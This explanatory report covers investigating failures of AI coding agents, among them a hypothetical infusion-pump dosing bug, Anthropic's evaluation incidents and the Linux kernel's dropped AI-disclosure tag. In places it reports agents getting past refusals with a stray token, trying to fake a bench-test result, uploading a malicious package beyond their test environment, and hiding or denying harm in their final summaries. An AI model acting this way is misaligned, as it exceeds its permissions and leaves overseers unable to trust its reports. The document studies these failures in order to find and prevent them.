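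Both accounts come from people involved in the projects, and neither is a controlled comparison. Basgen and Frain give no defect count and no results from an independent security test. They also acknowledge that the AI leaves old code in place and that poor architecture persists until someone criticises it rigorously. A professional developer would help there. Staff would soon notice a wrong floor plan, but they could take much longer to notice a security hole in the accounts system. Deng, Fan and Meng found security holes in most of the applications they audited, so testing by people who know the work is a better safeguard against wrong results than against attackers.

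### When a lack of qualifications makes a difference

A person's lack of qualifications helped cause a failure if a qualified person would have rejected the same output. This substitution test changes only the person's competence, so the qualified person must have the same information, time and authority as the one who approved the output.

Suppose a junior developer approved the hospital's dosing change. Her inexperience made no difference if a senior developer would also have overlooked the connected scales. But if the screen had also shown a sample dose of 440 milligrams for a child weighing 44 pounds, a children's nurse would probably have stopped the change. Her lack of clinical knowledge would then be a cause, and the hospital would have to explain why it didn't require someone with that knowledge to approve a change to children's doses.

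The answer is often a probability. If 8 out of 10 qualified reviewers would reject a change, but only 3 out of 10 people with the actual reviewer's background would, a qualified reviewer would have cut the chance of approval from 70% to 20%. That is strong evidence that qualifications matter for this kind of change, though a qualified reviewer might still have approved this one.

For the VA tool, the answer depends on the fault. A contract specialist would probably have rejected the label on the ceiling lifts after reading the contract. Any careful engineer should have caught the identical $34 million values, so a lack of health care experience doesn't explain that fault. Lavingia's lack of qualifications affected the cancellations only if the tool's mistakes survived the later review. To find out, an investigator would need to know who reviewed each cancelled contract, what they knew about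 the service it paid for, and whether they had read more of the contract than the model had.

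## How can an investigator test whether the tool or the process was at fault?

Outsiders could not check the VA's reviews, but an investigator with access to an organisation's records can often find out more. The investigator can run the model again, give its task to someone else or show the code it wrote to new reviewers, and see whether the result changes.

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which push medicine from a syringe into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pumps accept orders in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the company asks a coding agent to add support for per-hour orders. The pump needs an hourly rate, so its software must multiply per-minute orders by 60 and leave per-hour orders unchanged. The agent's code does this correctly on the order screen. But the pump recalculates the rate whenever a nurse changes the syringe, and there the agent's code still multiplies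 every order by 60.

The update reaches the pumps on a trial ward. A child who weighs 20 kilograms has an order for 30 micrograms per kilogram per hour, which is 600 micrograms, or 0.6 milligrams, an hour. The syringe holds 1 milligram per millilitre, so the pump should run at 0.6 millilitres an hour. After a syringe change, the pump runs at 36 millilitres an hour. A nurse notices within seconds and stops it.

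### Save the evidence before repairing anything

Once patients are safe, the investigator should copy the evidence before anyone repairs the system. An administrator who tightens the agent's permissions that afternoon may erase the only record of what they were. The investigator needs:

- the exact versions of the model and the harness, with their settings
- the instructions, files and tool results that the model received
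- the log of every action the agent took
- the permissions in force at the time, and the ones that company policy called for
- each version of the code, with its test results, review comments and approvals

An organisation that routinely keeps such records will have less to reconstruct. Without them, even a careful replication can fail. In 12 of their 108 replications, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the reported incident, even after adjusting the set-up and trying other models. Seven of the 12 involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including a version of Amazon's Kiro incident. The reports described the harmful command but little of what the agent had seen beforehand, so the researchers had to guess that context. Their failure to reproduce the Kiro deletion therefore doesn't show that Kiro behaved well or that the report was wrong.

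The agent's own summary cannot replace the log. In 77 of the 136 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues recorded with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

### Find where the defect entered and which checks it passed

The investigator next looks for the earliest point where the fault appears. In the pump case, the written requirement is that hourly orders must work "wherever the pump calculates a rate". The developer copied that sentence into the request. The log shows that the harness gave the model the file containing the syringe calculation, and that the model's first draft left the multiplication in. Nobody edited that part afterwards, so the defect entered when the model generated the code. If the first draft had been correct and a developer had broken it while tidying up, the investigator could stop examining the model.

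The investigator then lists every check between that draft and the ward and asks whether each one ran and whether it could have exposed this fault.

| Check | Did it run? | Could it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No, because none of them changed the syringe |
| Code review by one engineer | Yes | Yes, if the engineer thought of the syringe calculation |
| Bench test on a real pump | No | Yes, because the procedure includes a syringe change |
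| Release approval | No | Yes, because it requires a bench-test result |

The last two checks did not run because an administrator had let the agent's account release updates directly, to speed up the trial. Company policy reserved that permission for the release manager.

This suggests that both the model and the company contributed, but the log cannot show how a different model, author or reviewer would have done. The investigator has to run the alternative to find out, as the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) suggests. They should change one factor at a time, because if they switch the model and rewrite the request together, they will not know which change made the difference.

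It often helps to restart a long agent session from a particular step instead of rerunning the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a full rerun is costly and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses restarts to score diagnoses. Each diagnosis identifies the step where the agent went wrong and a better action. The agent then continues from there several times, and the score is the share of replays in which it completes the task correctly.

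### Rerun the same request many times

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce correct code once and faulty code the next time. One rerun therefore proves little, and even a series of good results can mislead. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a replication causes no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%, and after 30 harmless sessions it could still be 11%.

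If the investigator runs the pump request 50 times with the same model and files, and 41 of the drafts contain the fault, the company can expect this model to repeat it on similar requests. If only one draft contains the fault, the original output was still wrong, but the company has less reason to change its tool.

Reruns show how often a model makes a mistake, but not why. To find out why, the investigator can edit one part of what the model sees and run it again. Wang and colleagues did this with 208 sessions in which agents had caused harm. They went back to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times, first with nothing changed and then with single edits, such as removing the request for that step or adding a warning. They counted an edit as identifying a cause only if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The neutral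 note is a control, since any extra text might change what a model does.

At least one edit met this standard in 118 of the 208 sessions, and two or more did in 62. Even by this strict test, many of the failures had several causes. Only 14 of the failures were slips that the model seldom repeated. In another 42 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful step even when directly shown a warning, which is strong evidence that the model was at fault.

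In the pump case, the investigator adds a sentence to the request saying that the pump recalculates its rate after a syringe change. The fault then appears in 3 of 50 drafts, compared with 40 of 50 when the added sentence is unrelated but the same length. The reminder clearly helps, but this doesn't prove that the original request was inadequate, because a reminder can also help a model use information it already had. Wang and colleagues found that in 64 of 164 harmful sessions from two models, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard. To judge whether the request was adequate, the investigator needs to know what a competent person would have done with it.

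All these reruns require the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn or changed without renaming. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) reports that AI code reviews produced far fewer findings when repeated about three months later under the same model name. Kwon had no way to check whether the model was the same, and concludes that an unchanged name does not guarantee consistent measurements. An investigator should run the tests soon after the incident and compare results from the same day. If only a later version is available, reruns can show whether the problem persists, but they are weaker evidence about the original model.

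### Put someone else in the same position

The substitution test began as a way to judge people fairly after an accident. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits it to Neil Johnston, who published an article on blame and punishment in 1995. Johnston thought that if a similarly qualified person would probably have done the same, seeing events as they appeared at the time, blame would only obscure weaknesses in the system. Reason also suggests asking peers of the person who made the error whether they could be sure of avoiding it.

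In a British case from 1978, the judge Lord Denning ruled that a single lapse could justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason objected to this harsher standard because everyone makes errors, so an employer who applied it consistently would eventually have to dismiss every pilot.

GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), written for an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, recommended the test to the aviation industry. It added that when someone fails the test because a peer would have acted differently, the organisation still has to ask whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error.

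British hospitals adopted the idea too. The National Patient Safety Agency built a decision tree around Reason's work, and NHS England later replaced the tree with *A just culture guide*. The current version, the *Being fair tool* (2025), starts with the substitution test. Staff may use the tool only after an investigation of the wider system has begun. If peers would have acted the same way, that investigation continues, normally without action against the individual.

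With a model, the investigator can actually carry out the substitution. Suppose the manufacturer had also considered a second model before the incident. The investigator gives that model the pump request 50 times, and it makes the error in 12 drafts, compared with 41 for the original model. The investigator then gives the same request and files to ten experienced engineers, and one makes the error. Since most competent people could avoid the error with the information provided, this was a model failure under the definition used here.

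The substitute model should be one that was available before the incident, because a later model's success would not show whether the company chose badly. The substitute engineers should know medical devices but not this particular pump. The manufacturer's own engineers may remember the syringe calculation from earlier work, so their success would not show that the request and files were enough. People in an experiment may also take more care than they would on an ordinary working day.

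Several models can share a weakness, as they did in the rebuilt incidents, so the investigator needs to compare the original model with human authors as well as with other models. If every available model would have made the same mistake, the original was no worse than its competitors, but the company may still have been wrong to give the task to any of them.

### Show the change to reviewers who do not know what happened

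Hindsight bias, which Cook warned about, makes a faulty line look obvious once everyone knows where it is. In a presentation on failure reviews, the Aerospace Corporation (2023) objects to the familiar complaint that the right expert could have caught a problem months earlier by looking at the data, arguing that nobody knew the outcome then, that critics pick out the relevant details afterwards, and that the same people found and fixed many other problems.

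A blind re-review reduces this bias. The investigator gives the change to qualified reviewers who have not heard about the incident, with the same screen, information and time that the original reviewer had. The change should be mixed in with several ordinary ones so that it doesn't stand out. Other reviewers should get a corrected version, to show how often people object even when the code is right.

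Suppose 12 reviewers see the faulty pump code and three identify the problem. Another 12 see the corrected code, and one wrongly raises the same concern. Most competent reviewers would then probably have approved the faulty change, so the engineer who approved it deserves little blame. With only 12 people, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 53%, but even 53% would be too low to rely on one reviewer for a pump.

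This method tends to overestimate how well ordinary review works, because people who know they are in a study are likely to be more alert. Employees also hear about serious incidents quickly, so the investigator may need outside reviewers. They may know less about the product, which lowers the estimate. If the original reviewer had 40 changes to approve that day, the investigator should reproduce that workload too, or run the exercise once with the actual workload and once with a reasonable one. A large difference would suggest that the workload was at fault.

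### Replay the action with the intended permissions

If an agent acted on a live system, the investigator can repeat the action in a copy of that system, set up with the permissions the organisation had meant to use. Evidence of those intended permissions, such as a written policy, must date from before the incident, because afterwards anyone can design permissions that would have stopped that particular command.

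An investigator can repeat the agent's recorded commands, which tests the controls, or let the model decide again, which tests the model and the controls together. The pump investigation uses both methods. When the investigator repeats the recorded release command, the release system rejects it under the intended permissions because there is no bench-test result, but releases the update under the permissions that were in force at the time.

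The investigator then lets the agent continue after the refusal, because an agent may try to get around it. The agent at PocketOS did so when it found a token in an unrelated file. In 18 of 20 replays, the pump agent reports that it needs a bench test and stops. In the other two, it tries to enter the test result itself, but the system accepts results only from a technician. A technician then runs the bench test on the faulty software and sees the rate jump to 36 millilitres an hour. The company's normal controls would therefore have kept the update off the ward.

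A reconstructed context never matches the original exactly. It may lack old data, other users or a slow connection that affected what the agent did. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the question of whether a reconstruction is good enough to analyse from the question of what caused the failure. If the agent does not repeat the original action even with the original permissions, the investigator should first suspect the reconstruction.

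### From test results to a verdict

The results only make sense together, so the table shows what common patterns of results suggest when the model's output was wrong. "Intended checks" are checks the organisation had planned or could reasonably have been expected to have.

| Model repeats the error | Competent people make it | Intended checks stop it | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | No | Model failure |
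| Often | Rarely | Yes | Both |
| Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Both, but a new model may help little |
| Often | Often | Yes | Organisational failure |
| Often | Often | No | Neither shown; examine the requirement |
| Never | Any result | Any result | Cannot tell until the investigator explains the difference |
| Original version or context lost | Any result | Any result | Usually cannot tell about the model |

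The pump case matches the second row. It counts as a model failure because most engineers did well with the same information, and as an organisational failure because the company had weakened a control that would have stopped the update. Both pass the but-for test, since avoiding either failure would have kept the ward safe. The reviewer also let the fault through by approving the update, but the blind re-review gives no reason to call that careless.

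Some results would change the verdict to a harness failure. If the company had set the permissions correctly and the tool had ignored them, the release would go through in the replay when it should not. If the harness had dropped the file with the syringe calculation, competent people given the same incomplete files would often make the same error. An investigator using the fourth row of the table would then wrongly blame the organisation, so they have to check the log first.

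The investigator should decide what counts as "often" and "rarely" before running any tests, so that nobody can adjust the definitions to suit the result. If five of the ten engineers had made the error, the investigator could fairly answer "cannot tell" when asked whether the request was adequate. The company could still correct its permissions without waiting for a clearer answer.

### How reruns changed Anthropic's verdict

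Anthropic used several of these methods to investigate its models' break-ins during security tests. The models were told to attack a fictional company, and their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave Anthropic's first, more lenient verdict on the models. It described their belief that everything was simulated as "arguably" reasonable, in effect saying that they had been given bad information.

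The later assessment tested whether the model acted as it did because it mistakenly believed the internet was not real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anthropic restarted the model from the point just before it committed to this plan and added clues that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued to act outside its test environment about 45% of the time, with or without the clues, so mistaken belief was not a sufficient explanation.

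When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90% of runs when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The wording and position of an instruction can therefore affect how well a model appears to behave in such a test.

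Anthropic also built a replica of the situation and substituted newer models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true of the replica, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic still counts the misconfiguration as a cause, so it in effect found both the tool and the process at fault. It acknowledges limits to these findings, including that edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment and that a restarted model may continue misbehaviour already in its history. Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts and its staff. Few customers could repeat the work, because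 they lack the vendor's access to old models and its tools for examining them.

### The two-by-two experiment

A company deciding where to spend money may want to know how much it would gain from a better model and how much from a better process. It can find out by trying the current model and a better one, each with the current process and a better one, on the same work. For example, the pump manufacturer could put 1,000 past change requests through each of the four combinations in a test system, then have experts search the approved code thoroughly for defects that every check had missed.

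Suppose these are the numbers of escaped defects:

| | Weak process | Better process |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 10 | 3 |
| Better model | 6 | 2 |

Making both changes prevents 8 of the 10 defects. The better model alone prevents 4 and the better process alone prevents 7. These add up to 11, so their effects overlap, and the share attributed to each depends on which change comes first. If the company changes the model first, the model accounts for 4 prevented defects (from 10 to 6) and the process for another 4 (from 6 to 2). If it changes the process first, the process accounts for 7 (from 10 to 3) and the model for only 1 (from 3 to 2).

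One solution is to average over the two orders:

model = (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5

process = (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5

The two shares add up to 8. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses it when several steps in an agent's run interact.

If the same ten defects arise each time and neither change creates new ones, 1 could be prevented only by the better model, 4 only by the better process, and 3 by either, while 2 would escape even with both. Averaging splits the 3 shared defects equally between the model and the process. This is a convention, and the company could just as well report them as preventable by either change.

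These shares apply only to the two models and two processes that the company compared. Suppose it had instead tried an even stronger new model, which left 2 escaped defects with the weak process and 1 with the better process. The model's share would rise to (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 and the process's share would fall to (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, even though the old model, the weak process and the original 10 defects would be the same. So 5.5 out of 8 does not mean that the process was 69% to blame. The figure describes the benefit of a particular improvement, and whether the company should already have made that improvement is a separate question.

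The calculation is also little help with a single incident. If a better model alone or a better process alone would have prevented the pump's error, averaging gives each half the credit, no matter how careless one side was.

Small counts add uncertainty. If defects occur independently and average 10 per trial, more than a quarter of trials will produce 6 or fewer, or 14 or more. The drop from 10 to 6 could therefore be due to chance. The company would need more changes or several repetitions before relying on the shares.

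### An experiment on process and capability

Kwon, an independent researcher, had written a structured protocol for AI code review and wanted to know whether such a process mattered more than the model's capability. Kwon first ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces part of a system to see what that part contributes, and then a larger two-by-two experiment. The ablation study shows how easily results from such experiments can mislead.

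The first test used five files from AI agent projects. A quality-assurance engineer had read them and recorded eight problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the files twice, once with the protocol and once with a simple request to find defects. It fully identified two of the eight problems with the protocol and none without it. Counting partial matches, it identified five with the protocol and four without it.

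This was weak support for the protocol because the whole difference in full matches came from two problems. Both reviews had also taken place in the same session, so the first could have influenced the second, and the person who graded the results knew which review was which. Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions, three times for each method, with a grader that did not know which method had been used. The protocol found 6 of a possible 24 and the simple request found 5. Kwon reported that the original contrast had not held up. He also withdrew an earlier claim about how the two methods graded severity, after blind graders downgraded or rejected every finding that the original reviews had put in the top category.

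Kwon wrote down the plan and the rules for interpreting the results before running the two-by-two experiment. He compared a smaller and a larger model, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each with the long protocol and with a one-sentence request. The experiment had 184 runs on 20 files, 13 of which contained a total of 16 known problems. The table shows the change in the share of problems found, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

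| Scoring | Protocol instead of one sentence | Larger model instead of smaller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full and partial matches (main measure) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |
| Full matches only | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) |

On the main measure, the protocol made results slightly worse. Kwon's rules did not cover that outcome, so the official result was "cannot decide". When only full matches counted, the larger model had a clear advantage. The protocol again showed no benefit in a repeat with the previous generation of models. Kwon concludes that the study does not show that process matters more than capability. This admission is credible because it goes against his own protocol.

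The study is small. Three of the 16 problems went undetected in every combination and a fourth in all but one, which leaves about 12 that could reveal a difference. All the models in the two-by-two experiment came from one company. The protocol was also far longer than the one-sentence request, so its length, rather than its structure, may have caused the harm.

"Process" here also means only the instructions given to an AI reviewer. The experiment did not vary human review, bench tests or permissions, and it measured how many known problems the reviewer found, not how many defects reached a live system. A pump manufacturer could not use the results to argue that a better model would make up for a missing bench test, but they do give the company a reason to test whether a long review checklist helps.

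## Which review and sign-off practices leave evidence that separates the causes?

The investigator in the pump case could reach a verdict because the company had kept the request, the model's first draft and the release settings. Many safeguards don't leave this kind of evidence. Requiring two people to approve every change may stop some bad ones, but after a failure the approvals show only who signed off and when. Saving the model's first draft doesn't prevent failures, but it can show whether the model or a later editor introduced a fault. An organisation that wants to know why its software failed must already have adopted some practices for the evidence they leave.

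### What an approval shows

Review tools typically record an approval as a name, a time and a version of the code. This record shows that someone clicked a button and, if they could also have blocked the change, that they had a chance to stop it, but it doesn't show that they read anything before approving.

Suppose the engineer who reviewed the pump update had instead written: "I checked build 212 against requirement 8. I changed the syringe on a bench pump during one per-minute order and one per-hour order, and both rates stayed correct. I did not test a restart. R. Shah, pump software engineer."

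If a pump later runs at the wrong rate after a restart, the company's own record shows that Shah had not tested a restart, so the investigator need not ask whether she overlooked the fault. The company released the update anyway, and the investigator should ask who accepted that gap and why. If the rate goes wrong after a syringe change, then either Shah did not do the test as she described it, the test was too narrow, or the ward received a different build. The investigator can check each of these.

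Shah's job also matters, because a pump engineer can vouch for the calculation but may not know which doses make sense for a small child. The record shows whether anyone with clinical knowledge signed.

Such a statement might take ten minutes to write, and people in a hurry will copy last week's. Signs of this include identical wording on unrelated changes and approvals that arrive sooner than anyone could have run the test. If managers use the records mainly to find someone to punish, reviewers will write as little as they can and stop admitting what they left out.

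### Amazon's approval rules

After its cost tool went down, Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack pointed out that the company had not explained who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

Those details determine what evidence the rule would leave. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the next hour, the log will show that approval, but not that anyone agreed to a particular deletion. Approving each change separately would leave better evidence but take much longer. As a compromise, the colleague could approve access on a form that lists everything the role allows. In the December incident, such a form could have shown whether anyone knew how broad the engineer's role was.

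Requiring a second engineer's approval takes that engineer's time and delays repairs when a service is down. The approval is likely to become a formality fastest during such outages, because two people on night duty can approve each other's requests without reading them to restore the service sooner. A company can avoid this by letting one person act alone in an emergency, logging those cases separately and having someone review them the next day. Otherwise, nobody can later tell the hurried approvals from the careful ones.

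The other Amazon rule, that more senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, may never have existed. Rogelberg, citing the Financial Times, describes an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce services, before the March 2026 meeting about outages in the online shop. Treadwell wrote that the meeting would partly cover new limits on how engineers use AI, including this requirement. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and publicly denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. A manager may have proposed a rule that the company did not adopt, in which case the email and the denials are both genuine.

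Amazon seems to have slowed some releases. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about a temporary programme to add "controlled friction" to software changes in roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' ordering and payments. Fortune (2026), relying on CNBC, attributes the phrase "controlled friction" to Treadwell. Amazon's denial concerned rules for people using AI, so the programme would not contradict it if the extra steps applied to every change in those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

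Other companies may be tempted to copy the reported rule that a senior engineer must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior staff. The sign-off would show whether an experienced engineer had accepted a faulty change, which bears on the claim that inexperience was to blame. But a senior engineer may know no more than a junior one about the field the software is used in. The rule would also distort comparisons between junior staff's AI-assisted changes and their other changes, because only the AI-assisted ones would get the extra review. A fall in escaped defects among those changes might come from the review rather than the tool.

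Requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes could also take more time than they have. If 60 junior and mid-level engineers each submit 10 such changes a week to 10 senior colleagues, each senior engineer gets 60 to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes 15 hours a week. If the seniors have only five hours, they will spend five minutes on each change, and the log will look the same as if they had spent 15. Junior engineers would also have a reason not to mention that they had used AI. A rule that covers all changes to the most critical systems, whether or not AI was used, avoids that incentive.

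### What happened to the Linux kernel's AI tag

The Linux kernel project has tried to get such admissions from its contributors. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the world's server software. Developers send proposed changes (patches) to public mailing lists, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel accept or reject them.

An earlier version of *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to patches made with AI tools. The line named the tool, the exact model version and any specialised analysis programs used. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for collecting this detail in a July 2026 message, *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, the project could find the patches that might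 be affected. If a model tended to introduce particular security flaws, the project could look for them in every patch made with that model. Corbet was not sure the detail would ever prove useful for either purpose.

The security reason is a good one for separating causes. A contributor's carelessness may explain one bad patch, but it would not easily explain the same flaw in 30 patches by 30 people who used the same model. The search needs the model's version, however, which the project soon dropped from the tag. Christian Brauner, another maintainer, proposed in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) that the tag should read only "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model. He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. By October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described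 the tag in this short form.

Maintainers could not learn much even from the short form. Hildenbrand (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, wrote that he could not tell from a tag how a contributor had used a model, and that without a tag he could not tell whether they had used one at all. A contributor to the same discussion asked how much help from a model made the tag necessary, since the guidance did not distinguish a patch that a model wrote in one go from one whose author had carefully reviewed the output.

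Most contributors seem to have ignored the rule. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using language models. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10% because it counts contributors rather than changes, but few maintainers thought the tag captured most AI use.

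Missing tags can hide part of the difference in defect rates between AI-assisted patches and others. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patches had help from AI, but only 10 of those carry the tag. Defects turn up in 4% of the patches that had help and 2% of the others. The tagged patches then have a defect rate of 4%, and the 90 untagged ones, 40 of which also had help, have a rate of about 2.9%. AI-assisted patches are twice as likely to be defective as the others, but tagged patches are only about 1.4 times as likely to be defective as untagged ones. If the people who disclose their tools are also more careful than average, the recorded difference could disappear.

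Some contributors had never read the rule, others kept quiet because they feared hostility towards people who use AI, and few maintainers asked. A developer in an earlier exchange about Brauner's proposal pointed out that a contributor can deny using a model and nobody can prove otherwise. Nobody seems to have made much use of the tags that did exist. In September Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, joked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag offered a way to check. But with so many tags missing, a count could have given only a minimum for the number of AI-assisted changes.

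The kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman had defended it in July, writing that he wanted a "signal" so that he could review AI-assisted patches accordingly, but Linuxiac reports that he now supported removing it. On 16 October, Linuxiac noted that the removal was not yet final. The guidance did not include the tag in early November, so the change appears to have gone through.

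Torvalds argued that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. That is a sensible test for accepting a patch, since a bad patch should be rejected whoever or whatever wrote it, but it doesn't help anyone find out later whether a particular model keeps making the same mistake. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is true, but it was nearly as hard to tell under the earlier rule, because most people ignored it.

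### What the kernel still asks for

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and participants at the meeting suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter has room for more detail than a tag, but it is not normally kept in the commit message, so an investigator who starts from a faulty line of code has to find the right email.

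A separate document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, lists what contributors can disclose, including the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts of the patch that a tool affected, and how they tested the result. Linuxiac reports that the plan to drop the tag did not change the guidance on generated content. The prompt is the most useful of these for separating causes, because it helps to show whether the model had adequate instructions. A summary of a long session is weaker evidence, because the contributor decides what to leave out and may not realise which detail mattered.

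The current Linux kernel documentation still requires a human signature. An AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, and a person must review all the AI-generated code, add their own line and take full responsibility for the contribution. By adding the line, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code. Signing takes almost no effort and reliably shows who is answerable. But the line is mainly a legal statement about where the code came from, and contributors add it whether they tested a patch for a week or not at all.

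Maintainers can learn more by questioning contributors. Under the guidelines, contributors should be able to defend everything they submit, and a maintainer can request a fuller explanation or extra tests. Because the discussion is public, the answers are evidence of how well a contributor understood the patch before anyone knew it would fail. This is the best evidence of competence in the kernel's process, but it also takes the most maintainer time, which the guidelines describe as scarce. When too many patches arrive, maintainers are likely to stop asking questions before they drop other parts of the review.

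The kernel also has a rule for AI tools that search for bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the tool must try to create a reproducer, a small program or procedure that makes the bug appear, and later confirm that the fix works. If the tool could not produce a reproducer, or could not build or test the fix, the submission must include that fact. Disclosing what nobody tested takes little effort and helps an investigator a great deal, as Shah's note about the restart did.

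Other open-source projects, including Gentoo (a version of Linux) and NetBSD (a separate operating system), have banned AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware. A ban may reduce bad submissions or legal risk, but it leaves very little evidence about causes. If a defect came from a model, the project learns that somebody broke the rule, and that person had a strong reason not to record the prompt or the model. The ban mostly burdens honest contributors. It can also become a formality without anyone noticing, since contributors may be submitting a lot of AI code without disclosing it.

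### Let the tools write the provenance record

The kernel project relied on volunteers to describe their own work. A company can have the harness write the provenance record automatically, including the model's version and everything it received and produced. A contributor to the kernel discussion suggested that agents could add the tag themselves, since they are supposed to read the kernel's guidance before writing a patch. Ordinary software in the harness would do this more safely than the model, which might omit the tag or get its own version wrong.

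The person who approves a change should record what they understood about it, because a log can't capture that. The model used should be logged automatically so that nobody has to remember it.

Full records contain passwords, patient details and company secrets that people have pasted into requests, so the company has to restrict who can read them. They also take up space, which tempts administrators to delete them early. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and a defect stays dormant for three months, as one of the bugs behind Microsoft's November outage did, the record of the change that introduced the defect will be gone by the time the company needs it. For a critical system, it makes more sense to keep the records for as long as the code is in use.

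Since a vendor can change a model without renaming it, the company could also run the same small set of requests every week. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the model or harness had changed around that time.

### Keep the code as it was before review

Developers often tidy a change before merging it, and many combine all its intermediate versions into one. This makes the final code easy to read, but it removes the record of who introduced a fault, which three saved versions would usually preserve.

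| Model's first draft | Version sent to review | Approved version | Where the fault entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | In the model's output; the developer and the reviewer both missed it |
| Correct | Faulty | Faulty | When the developer edited or re-prompted; the reviewer missed it |
| Correct | Correct | Faulty | During review, for example in a hurried answer to a comment |
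| Faulty | Faulty | Correct | In the model's output, but review removed it |

The last row describes a success, and companies rarely save those, although they need them to count the defects that review catches.

Storing three versions of a text file takes very little space. The record becomes less useful as evidence when developers work with the agent privately and save only a polished result as the "first draft", so the harness should save the draft as soon as the model produces it. Successive versions of documents about incidents should be saved too. The public knows about the deleted reference to AI in Amazon's briefing note only because reporters had seen both versions.

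### Tests that somebody wrote before the code

Tests provide better evidence if a person writes them from the requirement before seeing any code. They can also prevent failures, but to use them as evidence, the company has to keep the date, the author and the results for both the first draft and the final version.

Suppose an engineer reads the pump requirement, that hourly orders must work wherever the pump calculates a rate, and writes a test that changes the syringe. If the model's draft fails the test, the company knows that a person working from the same requirement thought of a case the draft didn't handle. This is a small substitution test, done before any harm. If the engineer had also overlooked the syringe, that would suggest the requirement was too vague, although one person's oversight wouldn't prove it.

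If someone approved a change that had failed a test, the record suggests that the process was at fault. If the code passed every test and still harmed a patient, the investigator should look for a situation that the requirement or the tests didn't cover.

Independent tests need a second person who understands the requirement, and for a small change they may take longer to write than the code. The practice usually breaks down when a developer asks the agent to write the tests after the code is finished. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detect fewer faults at that stage. It also breaks down when someone edits a failing test until it passes. Both leave traces if the company stores the tests where the agent cannot change them and records when each one was added.

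The kernel's instructions for AI bug-finding, however, recommend writing a fix in the same session in which the model found the bug, because the model can still use its earlier reasoning. This may well produce better fixes, but a reproducer written in that session could be based on any misunderstanding the model had of the bug.

### Permission snapshots

A permission snapshot is a record of what an agent was permitted to do at a given time. The system should take one at the start of each session, whenever somebody changes a setting, and just before a release or a destructive command. The company also needs a dated copy of its policy to compare the snapshot with.

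If the permissions in the snapshot are broader than the policy allows, somebody loosened them or set them up wrongly, and the change log may record who. If the snapshot matches the policy and the agent still did harm within its permissions, the policy may have been too permissive. If the agent did something the recorded permissions did not allow, the harness or the cloud platform failed to enforce them. In Amazon's December incident, a snapshot that included Kiro's approval settings would have shown whether someone had turned the prompts off.

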